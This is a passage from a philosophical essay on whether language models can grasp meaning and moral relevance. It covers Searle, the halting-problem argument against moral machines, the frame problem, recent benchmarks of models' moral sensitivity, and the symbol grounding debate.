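| She gave her consent. | 0 | 0 | 0 | Operate |
| She refused her consent. | 1 | 0 | 1 | Do not operate |
| She chose to withdraw her consent. | 1 | 0 | 1 | Do not operate |
| She refused to withdraw her consent. | 1 | 1 | 0 | Operate |

All four answers are right. A programmer could pick these numbers by hand, but training on examples can also find numbers that work. In that case, nobody tells the network that refusing to withdraw consent leaves the consent in place. An observer can still state a rule that the network conforms to, which is to advise against surgery when exactly one of the two words occurs. This fits the suggestion in *Machines of Meaning* (2024) that rules are models of consistencies in behaviour rather than its source.

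*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) goes further and calls it nonsensical to look for rules behind a trained network's answers, because people trained it on examples that they did not express as rules. That seems too strong, since the rule in the small network is easy to find. Finding rules in a language model with billions of numbers is usually much harder.

"More than mathematical rules" can mean two things. It can mean more than moral rules that someone has written down, and trained networks already meet that standard. Stahl himself thought that programming meaning from the top down was not feasible and that a machine would have to learn. The phrase can also mean more than arithmetic, which no network has, because training is also a mathematical procedure.

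Wittgenstein's point about stated rules does not directly affect a system that works without them. But such a system still faces a version of the quus puzzle, because any finite set of training examples fits endlessly many rules. Barman and colleagues tested networks trained on addition with numbers longer than any in their training. The networks were almost perfect on the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range of lengths the networks could handle, but none eliminated the collapse. This suggests that the networks had learned something more like quus than plus.

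People also make mistakes in long sums, but their accuracy usually falls gradually, and someone who knows the method can find and correct the mistake. The collapse is good evidence that these networks had not acquired the general rule. It does not rule out that another trained system could, and a language model that passes the sum to a calculator program will get it right. Barman and colleagues add that success on any finite set of test questions would not prove that a model had the rule, which is true, but equally true of a pupil who gets full marks in an exam.

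They also see a difference in how the two are corrected. Other people in a shared practice keep correcting the pupil, while a model under test is compared only with a fixed record of other people's judgments. This describes a test fairly, but it fits a model's whole history less well. People rate its answers during training, complain about them afterwards, and retrain it. Whether such correction makes the model a participant in the practice depends on what it takes to share a life with others.

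### Parts and wholes

A network may understand something even though no single multiplication in it does, just as a person understands things though none of her cells do. Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who study the brain, made this point against Searle. They and the philosopher Andy Clark agreed with him about programs like Schank's but thought he was wrong about networks, which work more like the brain does.

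Searle died in 2025, but his reply to an earlier proposal suggests what he could have said about networks. Some researchers had proposed a program that simulates every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man turning the valves of a vast set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, until the right Chinese answer comes out. In his view, neither the man nor the pipes nor the two together understand Chinese, because the simulation copies only the form of what the brain does. He also applied his original argument to "any Turing machine simulation" of the mind, meaning a simulation by any program an ordinary computer could run. A man with enough paper could do a language model's arithmetic by hand, and he would not learn from the sums that they concerned a patient's consent.

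The argument therefore applies to trained networks, but it is weaker there. In the original room, Searle could appeal to his own ignorance of Chinese. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the man at the valves in the water-pipe version merely keeps the system going, so the example rests on a feeling that waterworks do not understand.

We have reason to distrust that feeling about a system so large and slow. If a network carries out 100 billion multiplications to choose one word, a man doing one multiplication a second without a break would need more than 3,000 years to choose it. The Churchlands compared Searle with someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The person sees no light because the magnet's waves oscillate far too slowly to be visible.

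The fact that every step in a language model is arithmetic is not enough to prove that the model doesn't understand what it writes, though none of this shows that it does.

### A limit from the halting problem

A recent argument for a limit on moral machines relies on the mathematics of computing. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the computation will stop. Suppose such a checker existed. We could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, runs for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run for ever. The checker would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

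Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, applies this to machines that infer their moral principles from data. He imagines a military drone with three commitments: to destroy military targets, to minimise collateral damage and to respect international law. The drone is already on course for an airbase when civilians gather there, and it must work out whether striking is still consistent with all three. If the calculation never ends, the drone will hit the base without having decided to. A "Moral Checking Machine" would guard against this by determining in advance whether the drone will always reach a decision, but Passamonti argues that Turing's proof makes such a machine impossible. He concludes that the drone is not a moral agent, since a moral agent must be able to decide in every situation, and extends this conclusion to every system that learns its morality from data, including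 neural networks.

The conclusion does not follow from the proof. Turing showed that no single method works for all programs, but engineers can still prove that a particular program always stops, and for many programs this is easy. The small consent network finishes after a few additions and comparisons, whatever the record contains. A language model also does a limited amount of arithmetic for each word, and its operators can limit the number of words. Passamonti stresses that nobody can read the moral knowledge inside a trained system, but we don't have to read a network's numbers to count its steps. If a program might run indefinitely, the engineers could add a timer that aborts the strike when no decision comes within two seconds. Passamonti might object that aborting by default isn't a decision, but a soldier with standing orders to hold fire when in doubt does much the same, and we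 don't usually deny that he is a moral agent.

Passamonti's standard is also too strict for people. He writes that a human operator "would always decide on a new action", but he gives no argument for this, and people do freeze or hesitate until it is too late. It is also hard to see how he could exempt people from Turing's result. He assumes that moral reasoning can take the form of an algorithm, and he models the drone's reasoning on a psychological theory of how people reason. If human deliberation is a computation, no general checker could predict for every possible deliberator whether she will reach a verdict. If it is not, he needs a separate argument to show that, because the halting problem applies only to computations.

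Time limits are more relevant to moral decisions. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) studies problems that a computer could solve in principle, but not in a reasonable time. Its introductory example is a salad bar with 30 ingredients, where the taste of each ingredient depends on the others in the salad. There are 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and trying one a second would take about 34 years. A hospital choosing which of 30 patients to treat would face the same number of combinations if the benefit to each patient depended on who else was treated.

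Stenseke finds that utilitarian, Kantian and virtue-based theories all lead to problems of this kind, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, so a machine has to settle for decisions that are good enough. He thinks we can use the same limits to work out what to expect of people who try to follow these theories. A judge, for example, could never compare every possible combination of sentences for a long list of defendants, so she relies on precedent and rules of thumb.

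## Telling which facts matter morally

A judge can use a rule of thumb only after she has noticed what kind of case she is dealing with. Stahl thinks computers fail at this earlier step. In his example of the old lady on the pavement, nobody can tell from the push alone whether it was wrong, and he mentions further facts that might settle it:

| Further fact | What it may change |
|---|---|
| A reckless skater was about to hit her. | The push was a rescue. |
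| She had asked for the push. | She agreed to it, which may make it permissible. |
| The person pushing her wanted a lorry to run her over. | The push was attempted murder. |
| A bird flew past and startled the person pushing her. | The push was an accident. |
| He had just taken drugs that impaired his judgement. | He may be less to blame for the push, but to blame for taking the drugs. |
| She crossed the street safely. | No harm came of it, which matters most to a utilitarian. |

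These facts also depend on one another. The skater justifies the push only if the road was safer than the pavement, and the old lady's request counts for less if she was confused about where she was. No one can list the facts that never matter, either. The colour of her coat is normally irrelevant, but it matters if somebody paid the man to kill a woman in a red coat.

Stahl concludes that no algorithm determines in advance which facts are relevant. People can decide, he says, because they are in the situation and help to create it through their interaction. His example casts some doubt on this explanation. His readers were never on that pavement and have only a few sentences to go on, as a language model would, yet they see at once that the lorry matters. Stahl could reply that they have spent their lives among pavements, lorries and old people. That may well be how people acquire the ability,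 but it doesn't show that there is no other way.

### Why rules of relevance run out

Researchers in artificial intelligence met a version of this difficulty long before Stahl. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted a program to work out the effects of actions by logic, described what they called the frame problem. A programmer can state that a push changes where the old lady is standing, but the program cannot infer from this by logic alone that the colour of her coat and the name of the street stay the same. Each of these facts needs its own statement, and a program that covers 100 kinds of action and 1,000 kinds of fact could need nearly 100,000 such statements. Logicians have largely solved this technical problem by having the program treat a fact as unchanged unless some stated effect changes it.

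Philosophers took up the wider problem of how a system can find the few facts relevant to its task without going through everything else it knows. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a series of imaginary robots. The first has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon carrying the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The second robot is built to work out the consequences of its actions, and it has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. The third can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, identifying thousands of irrelevant consequences one at a time so that it can ignore them, when the bomb explodes.

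The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), argued that adding more rules would not help. Suppose a programmer adds the rule "When someone pushes a person into a road, check for traffic." To apply it, the program must first recognise that someone is being pushed into a road. If the scene is a theatre stage with a cardboard lorry, the rule does not apply, so the programmer adds a rule for telling stages from streets. But the program then needs another rule to pick out the features that show the scene is a stage. The regress can end only in something that is not a rule. For people, Dreyfus thought, it ends in practical skill, which they have because they have bodies and needs and are always involved in some situation. Stahl says that he reached many of the same conclusions.

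John McDowell made a related argument about people in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He describes a kind person as reliably sensitive to what a situation requires of her. However carefully we wrote down what she knows as a set of rules, applying them mechanically would strike us as wrong in some cases. Take the rule "Never push anyone into the road." It forbids saving the old lady from the skater, so we add "unless this prevents a worse injury." The rule still forbids pushing a woman across the road in her wheelchair when she asks for help. If we make an exception for requests, the rule allows us to push a suicidal woman in front of a lorry if she asks us to.

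McDowell does not prove that such repairs never end. He relies partly on Wittgenstein's discussion of rules and partly on his readers' experience of moral life. A utilitarian could answer that a single rule, to maximise happiness, covers every case. But anyone applying that rule still has to notice for themselves which facts about the street will affect people's happiness.

### From rules to learning

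These arguments are strong against the top-down machine, which needs a programmer to state in advance what matters, but they do not show that no computer can tell what matters. Nobody has written satisfactory rules for recognising a cat in a photograph, because a cat may be curled up, half hidden or missing an ear. But networks trained on labelled photographs recognise cats very well. A system might likewise learn to judge moral relevance case by case, although nobody could write down how it does so.

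A trained network still runs an algorithm, as Stahl might object. Its numbers are normally fixed before a new case arrives, so in a sense its response to any description is settled in advance. But if that response is reliably good, an algorithm can pick out the relevant facts, and Stahl's claim is false. If he means only that nobody can state such an algorithm as a list of rules, he may be right, but that does not rule out learning. McDowell's argument does not rule it out either, because a network's billions of numbers are not a moral code that a person could read and apply.

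Dreyfus later accepted that networks can do without rules of relevance, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do. In 1992 he and his brother Stuart told a story about an army network that had learned to spot tanks hidden in a forest. It did well until the researchers took new photographs. They had originally photographed the forest with tanks on a sunny day and without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. Nobody seems to have traced the original experiment, and it may never have happened, but the worry is reasonable, because a network can give the right answers for a while by relying on the wrong facts.

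Experiments can test whether a system can tell which facts matter morally. Its judgement should stay the same when researchers change a morally irrelevant detail, and should change when they alter a relevant one.

### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

Many tests of language models skip the step that concerns Stahl, which is selecting the facts that matter morally. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out that the people who write test cases leave out irrelevant background details, use words such as "steal" or "save" that show what is at stake, and usually end with a choice between two options. These writers have already selected the relevant facts, much as the designer of a consent form does when she leaves no space to record the patient's fear.

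The first of two experiments used 12 cases of this kind from published collections. Six models each listed the morally relevant features of the case, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a verdict and named any missing information. Twenty-two members of the public did the same for three cases each. Another 590 people then judged the answers only by comparing them in pairs.

For the second experiment, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to remove morally loaded language from unpublished stories and surround the morally relevant features with irrelevant details. An independent moral philosopher chose the best 12 results. This time professional philosophers also wrote answers, and 586 new raters made the comparisons.

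Kilov and colleagues analysed the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a score β. The probability that raters prefer system i to system j is

P(i beats j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ).

The score for the public's answers is set at zero, so a model with a score of 0.33 wins about 58 per cent of its comparisons with them. This table converts the published scores for the task of identifying relevant features:

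| Model | Share won against the public, standard cases | Share won, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Four models did better than the public on the standard cases, and three did worse on the new ones. Kilov and colleagues call this a "striking reversal", but even Claude, which did worst, won about two comparisons in five. On the new cases, no model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion, which suggests that the models were weak mainly at finding and weighting the relevant facts.

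However, the researchers entered only the best of the public's answers for each case, preferring the most extensive and persuasive justifications. They had four to six to choose from for each standard case, and they selected answers to the new cases the same way. This makes the models' loss less damning and their earlier win more impressive. The researchers also picked the philosophers' answers, which did no better than the public's. Either training in moral philosophy does not help people notice what matters, or these raters could not tell that it had.

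The cause of the models' decline is also unclear. The new cases contained more clutter and fewer loaded words, and they could not have appeared in the models' training data. Any of these differences could explain the result. GPT-4o, which had edited the new cases, was one of the three models that did not fall behind.

### Changing a detail that should not matter

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested the effect of irrelevant material more directly. They collected 30 short stories and 30 images, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. In one unpleasant story, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a railway station. The researchers put such a story before a moral choice and joined the two with the word "later". In the clear cases, one option was plainly better, such as helping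 the victim of a hit-and-run driver instead of ignoring him. They then measured the probability that the model would choose the option that followed the moral rule:

| Model | No story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |

The paper's headline result, a drop of over 30 per cent, comes from Llama 3.2 alone. About two thirds of that drop also occurred with a neutral story, which means much of it was a reaction to extra text of any kind rather than to an unpleasant experience. GPT-4.1, the only large model tested, hardly changed its choices. The other three models are very small, with about three or four billion adjustable numbers each.

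The instruction to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect in clear cases but did not remove it. One piece of Qwen3's reasoning included the possibility that the earlier experience had put the user in a bad mood, which suggests that the model was partly answering a different question. Because the story was about "you" and the question was which action "you" would take, a model might try to predict what a person in that mood would do, and the mood is relevant to that prediction.

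Morally irrelevant details affect people too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful, though other researchers dispute evidence of this kind. Many people might not count as moral agents if that required being unaffected by every irrelevant detail.

Deciding which details are irrelevant is itself a moral judgement. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists features known to change people's verdicts, including how close the people involved are to each other and how directly someone acts. Moral philosophers disagree about whether such features *should* make a difference. Some think it worse to push the old lady with one's own hands than to release a brake that lets a trolley roll into her, while others see no moral difference if the intention and the harm are the same.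 A model that treats the two cases alike may have missed a relevant detail, or its verdict may reflect the second view.

### Changing a detail that should matter

A system could pass every test of this sort by ignoring all changes, including the important ones. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, looked for this failure. They took 30 short descriptions of behaviour from earlier research and reworded them so that the meaning changed a lot but the words changed very little. In all, 374 people rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both. These are some of the average ratings:

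| Original, with the change in brackets | People, before and after | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame (shave) him | −2.9, 0.5 | −3.9, −3.8 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully (rightfully) convicted prisoners | 2.6, −1.4 | 3.9, 3.8 |
| Found an expensive briefcase and tried to locate its owner (key) | 3.4, −0.5 | 3.6, 3.7 |
| Closed the lift door on an elderly neighbour (mosquito) | −2.4, 1.2 | −3.5, −3.3 |

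Rewording the 30 items changed people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points. The average change was 0.42 points for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1, and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of Llama that its developers trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original wording, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the new wording.

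A surgeon's program that searches for the word "refused" makes the same kind of mistake as GPT-4o-mini did about the beard. Both respond to familiar words even when the meaning has changed. But Schröder and colleagues overstate their case when they infer from this that language models in general respond to the text rather than its meaning. The Llama-based models did respond to the changes, though less than people did. After correction for multiple comparisons, the correlation between their ratings of the old and new wordings did not differ significantly from the human one.

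The human ratings are not a perfect standard either. People gave an average of +1.8 to someone who "helped a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection". Some may have assumed that he wanted to go there, and others may have misread "into" as the more familiar "across". Even so, a model's mistakes on most of the examples are hard to excuse. A model that gives equal approval to freeing the innocent and freeing the guilty does not account for guilt, which is the morally relevant fact.

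### Comparing models with philosophers

Another approach is to have experts specify what a good answer should contain. *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, does this for 1,000 moral dilemmas. Scale Labs, which helped introduce it, counts 23,018 marking criteria across 16 settings, from personal relationships to bioethics. Because a dilemma may have several defensible answers, the criteria cover the reasoning as well as the verdict. One model writes an essay on the dilemma, and another checks it against each criterion. Strong models scored roughly 60 to 75 per cent, which looked like evidence that they overlook a good deal.

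Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, objected that this compares two different tasks. The philosophers had listed everything a good answer might mention, while the models had written an essay, which has to leave things out. Nobody had scored essays by philosophers, so it was unclear whether 60 per cent was a poor result. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write their own marking criteria for 100 of the dilemmas. The criteria written by three leading models captured between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' considerations.

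This comparison is fairer, but it may be too easy. Four much smaller models captured between 81.2 and 86.2 per cent of the philosophers' criteria. One of them, Mistral 7B, scored 85.7, above Gemini 2.5 Pro at 83.6, although its essays had scored far lower (54.1 against 71.9). Either small models notice nearly everything that a philosopher does, or a list of general considerations is enough to score well. One of Zhu and Lazar's example criteria is that an answer lists the stakeholders affected, which would suit almost any dilemma. It would help to test the criteria a model wrote for one dilemma against the philosophers' criteria for another.

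Zhu and Lazar also counted the considerations that only one side raised. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, they found 5,748 instances raised only by the models and 2,542 raised only by the philosophers. But nearly half of the models' extra items concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, which are features of a good essay rather than facts about the case. Consequences, harms and benefits made up 36 per cent of the philosophers' extra items but only 15 per cent of the models'. The philosophers more often added effects on someone's career or on an institution, which are much closer to Stahl's lorry and skater than advice about how to organise an answer is.

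Finally, Zhu and Lazar argued that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. The instructions had asked for criteria that most good answers would meet, and GPT-5.4 classified 44 per cent as failing this requirement. It drafted new versions, which another model reviewed. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The revision follows the test's instructions, but if moral sensitivity means noticing what is particular to a case, more general criteria leave out some of what the test should measure. The small model Qwen 3.5 9B did about as well as GPT-5.4 under both versions, scoring 72.4 against 70.2 before the revision and 89.5 against 89.9 after it.

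### A thousand cases with added noise

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) present another 1,000-case test, MORPH-1K, in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They built it to avoid both expensive human comparisons and using one model to mark another's moral judgement. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, which cover concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty in settings from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, listed the morally relevant features of each case. They then did the same after the researchers added one of Shaw and colleagues' stories, a set of irrelevant details or an unrelated chat.

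To compare the lists, the researchers used a program that turns a text into 4,096 numbers in such a way that texts with similar content get similar numbers. They measured how close two such sets of numbers are by their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| |b|),

where |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. With only three numbers each, (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) have a similarity of 8 / (3 × 3), or about 0.89. Identical texts score 1.

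The models' answers to the original and noisy cases had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86. For answers to unrelated cases, the average was 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. A very small model, which the researchers included as a check, often scored no higher than the unrelated cases did, so the measure can detect at least gross failures. Kilov and colleagues conclude that noise often changes how many features a model lists but leaves the content of the list largely intact.

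But a model can have a high average and still leave out an important fact. Suppose a model lists ten features of the old lady's case, and after the noise is added it still finds nine of them, each with a similarity of 0.9, but leaves out the lorry. If the remaining feature most similar to the lorry scores 0.6, the average is (9 × 0.9 + 0.6) / 10 = 0.87. This is higher than any of the eight models' averages, although the model has missed the fact that makes the push attempted murder. To tell how much of the difference comes from the noise, we would also need to know how similar two answers to the same clean case are.

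Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that stable answers are necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient. A model that gave the same general list for every case would be stable without being sensitive to the facts of any of them. Based on earlier research, they assume that the models do well on cases without noise, so MORPH-1K tests only whether the answers stay stable when noise is added.

### How far the results conflict

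Some of the disagreement between the optimistic and pessimistic results may reflect progress in the models. Kilov and colleagues (in their first study), Schröder and colleagues, and Shaw and colleagues all used models released by the spring of 2025, several of them small. MORPH-1K used models from 2026.

The cases also differ in a way that favours the optimists. In 2025, Kilov and colleagues removed morally loaded words from their stories, whereas MORPH-1K includes only stories with enough moral vocabulary, measured with a dictionary of such words, with priority given to those in which the relevant moral concern was clearest. Adding irrelevant details to a story that contains the word "betrayed" is an easier test than removing the word. GPT-5.4 wrote both the stories and the irrelevant details, so the details may have been easy for models to recognise as padding, though GPT-5.4 showed no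 obvious advantage over the other models. Two experts agreed that the details were irrelevant, but they checked only 30 stories.

The philosopher Seth Lazar co-wrote the pessimistic 2025 study and both optimistic 2026 papers. To his credit, he was willing to challenge a conclusion he had helped to publish. But the two later papers do not independently confirm each other, and neither collected new answers from people. The best way to settle the matter would be to repeat the 2025 comparison with current models and human answers that nobody has hand-picked.

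Even the pessimistic evidence does not support Stahl's general claim that computers do not know which of their data are relevant. In the harder experiment of 2025, three of the six models identified the relevant features about as well as the best available answers from the public. The evidence supports the weaker claim that models have sometimes relied on familiar phrases and missed a fact most people would notice. Further tests are needed to find out how often current models still do this.

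All these tests also describe the situation in words, and the writer has already reduced the endless features of a real street to a few sentences. Tests with video remove some of that help. A model that succeeds with text has shown that it can find the relevant facts among those the writer chose to mention. This is less than Stahl asks for, but more than a list of rules could do.

If a model reliably changed its judgement in the lorry and skater cases, and kept it the same when only the weather changed, it would be using the meaning of what it read. Someone could still deny that it grasps this meaning, perhaps because the old lady's safety does not matter to the model, or because it has only learned what people usually say about such cases. But they could no longer deny it on the grounds that the model cannot tell which facts are relevant.

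McDowell would ask for more than identifying the relevant facts. In his account, when a kind person sees that the old lady is in danger, seeing it already moves them to help, rather than just adding to a list of considerations. Kilov and colleagues likewise define moral sensitivity as identifying the relevant features and using them as the basis for action, but MORPH-1K tests only identification. They accept that success in analysing written cases does not show how a model will act.

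## What a body and senses would add

A language model might find every relevant fact in the story of the old lady without ever having seen a road, tripped on a kerb or had a bruise. This matters to Stahl because he thinks understanding meaning requires "a physical existence". A body comes first in his list of what an agent needs to share a life-world (the background of practices and assumptions that people rely on to understand one another).

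A body might matter for understanding meaning in three ways. It might be a useful source of evidence, because an agent that can look and touch finds out things that nobody has written down. It might be necessary for learning what words mean. Or bodily experience might be part of what some words mean, in which case no other evidence could replace it. Few people would deny that the senses provide evidence, but this is too weak for Stahl's purposes, since an agent can often get the same evidence from someone else's report.

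Stahl's text mostly supports the claim about learning. He writes that a body and the ability to learn would help an agent react to the outside world, which would allow others to socialise it "into a context of meaning". He cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose robots responded directly to what their sensors detected, for the shift towards embodied machines. Stahl is more cautious about whether experience is part of meaning, saying only that "maybe" emotions and physical equality with human beings are necessary for reasoning in a sufficiently human way. He also allows that an embodied agent that learns could understand other agents' life-worlds without sharing them. That would be hard to accept if understanding the words for an experience required having had it.

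Stahl does not argue in any detail that learning meanings takes a body, but other writers have.

### The dictionary and the octopus

A small dictionary might define "hurt" as "to cause pain", "pain" as "the feeling that an injury causes", "injury" as "harm to the body", and "harm" as "to hurt". These definitions are circular, but an English speaker can understand them because she already knows some of the words. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked what would happen to a learner who knew none of them.

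In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. If she already speaks another language, the task is difficult but perhaps possible, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way. If Chinese is to be her first language, Harnad thinks she will go from one meaningless symbol to the next forever, and that even the whole of Chinese literature would not help her.

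The symbol grounding problem is how a machine's symbols could have original meaning, rather than meaning derived from the people who interpret them. Unlike Stahl, Harnad also described in some detail how a machine might solve it:

1. The machine receives images of horses through its sensors and keeps copies of them, which allow it to judge how alike two horses are.
2. It learns which features distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and anything else it might confuse with them, and it attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Harnad suggested a neural network for this step.
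3. It learns to recognise stripes in the same way.
4. Someone tells it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and it can then recognise the first zebra it meets.

A word can therefore get its connection to the world through its definition, as long as the words in that definition are already connected. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) examined how many words a learner would need to know by other means, probably through the senses, to learn all the rest from definitions. About a tenth of a dictionary was enough to define the rest, and the smallest sufficient sets were roughly half that size. So a learner may need direct experience for only a small part of the vocabulary, but a model trained only on text has no such experience.

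Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding). They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers use the expressions to get across. In symbols,

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, so that M consists of pairs (e, i). To understand an expression e is to recover the intent i. Suppose a doctor presses on a patient's ribs and asks "Does that hurt?" She wants to know whether this pressure, in this place, is painful, and the patient understands her partly because he can feel where her hand is. A model that learns only by predicting text sees the first member of each pair and never the second. Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the relation between them, however much text it sees.

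Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who message each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It manages small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said this when A wrote something similar. But when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what she means. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it much the same question.

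The octopus could not pick a coconut out of a pile of objects or give useful advice about bears. Current language models can usually give sensible advice in such a case, even about combinations of objects and dangers they are unlikely to have read about. Bender and Koller thought a system without meaning would need to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up with what people want to say.

Their argument covers only systems that learn from the form of language alone. They expressly exempt training that adds photographs, or labels showing which sentences follow from which, because these supply some information about meaning. Developers now train most chat assistants on people's ratings, and many on images too. The assistants' success therefore doesn't refute the argument, nor does the argument show that today's assistants lack meaning.

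### Meaning without perception

Researchers disagree about whether a model that learns only from text could understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language processing researchers agreed that such a model could do so in a non-trivial sense.

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues for conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning lies mostly in its relations to other concepts rather than in a connection to objects. "Justice" and "wit" have meanings but no object one could point to, and "perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although no such machine can exist. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or consist of a barcode, because what makes it a stamp is roughly that one pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter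 gets delivered. The octopus may therefore know a good deal about what "coconut" means without knowing what a coconut looks like.

Piantadosi and Hill also explain how text could teach these relations. People used their concepts to write the text, so a learner can work backwards from it to those concepts, much as one can infer a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. Their example is AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It often arranges a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although its training data contained no zinc ions.

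The relations among words may not be enough to determine what each word refers to. A learner could know that "hot" and "cold" are opposites, and how each relates to hundreds of other words, and still not know which of them applies to the cup in front of her. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that this gap is small in at least one case. A model trained on text recovered the main structure of the relations among colours, and in other research a few examples connecting words to what they stand for were enough to align a model's structure with the real one. Apparently, text supplies much of the structure, and a little perception can then connect it to the world.

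*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects Piantadosi and Hill's conclusion even for "and", the word that suits their theory best. The conceptual role of "and" consists of a few rules: from "A and B" one may infer A, and from A together with B one may infer "A and B". Language models mostly follow these rules. The paper still holds that their "and" means nothing, because words have literal meanings only if they are produced with certain intentions, which models lack. If this is right, adding a camera would not help, since a robot might lack the intentions too. The argument therefore doesn't show that meaning requires a body, even though it counts against meaning in machines.

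Another proposal is that models borrow the connection from us. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy, or to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, without having perceived either, because they belong to a community with a history of using these names. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that models trained on the community's writing may inherit this ability in much the same way. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that people's bodily and social experience has already grounded the text, and that a model exploits this grounding without possessing it.

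The Andromeda example doesn't settle who is right. Someone who has never seen the galaxy has usually seen stars, and has perceived many other things. She relies on astronomers for the meaning of one word among thousands, but it may not be possible to rely on others for the meaning of every word.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think that language models can have their own connection to the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), they ask how a model's vectors, the lists of numbers it computes with, could refer to anything. Their answer, which resembles Dretske's, is that an internal state refers to something in the world if it has acquired the function of carrying information about it. Training on people's ratings can establish such a function. If raters know that cool running water soothes a burn and butter does not, and mark a model's answers accordingly, the training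 favours internal states that track a fact about burns, rather than just which words tend to occur together. Mollo and Millière conclude that neither a body nor additional senses are necessary or sufficient for reference.

This works only to the extent that the ratings depend on the facts. If raters also reward answers for sounding confident, training will favour states whose function is to impress raters. But children also learn partly from adults who are sometimes wrong or easily charmed, and we don't conclude that the children's words refer to nothing. *Understanding AI* (2024) treats grounding as a matter of degree and credits language models with an elementary form of it.

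In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) considers the most general version of the claim, that a being must have had senses at some time to think at all. He imagines a "pure thinker", an AI system that has never had any senses or even mental images. It judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Chalmers sees nothing incoherent in this, so he takes such a thinker to be possible unless someone finds a hidden reason why it isn't. One possible reason is the theory that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience. He accepts that this may be true of *red*, but finds it much less plausible for *two*.

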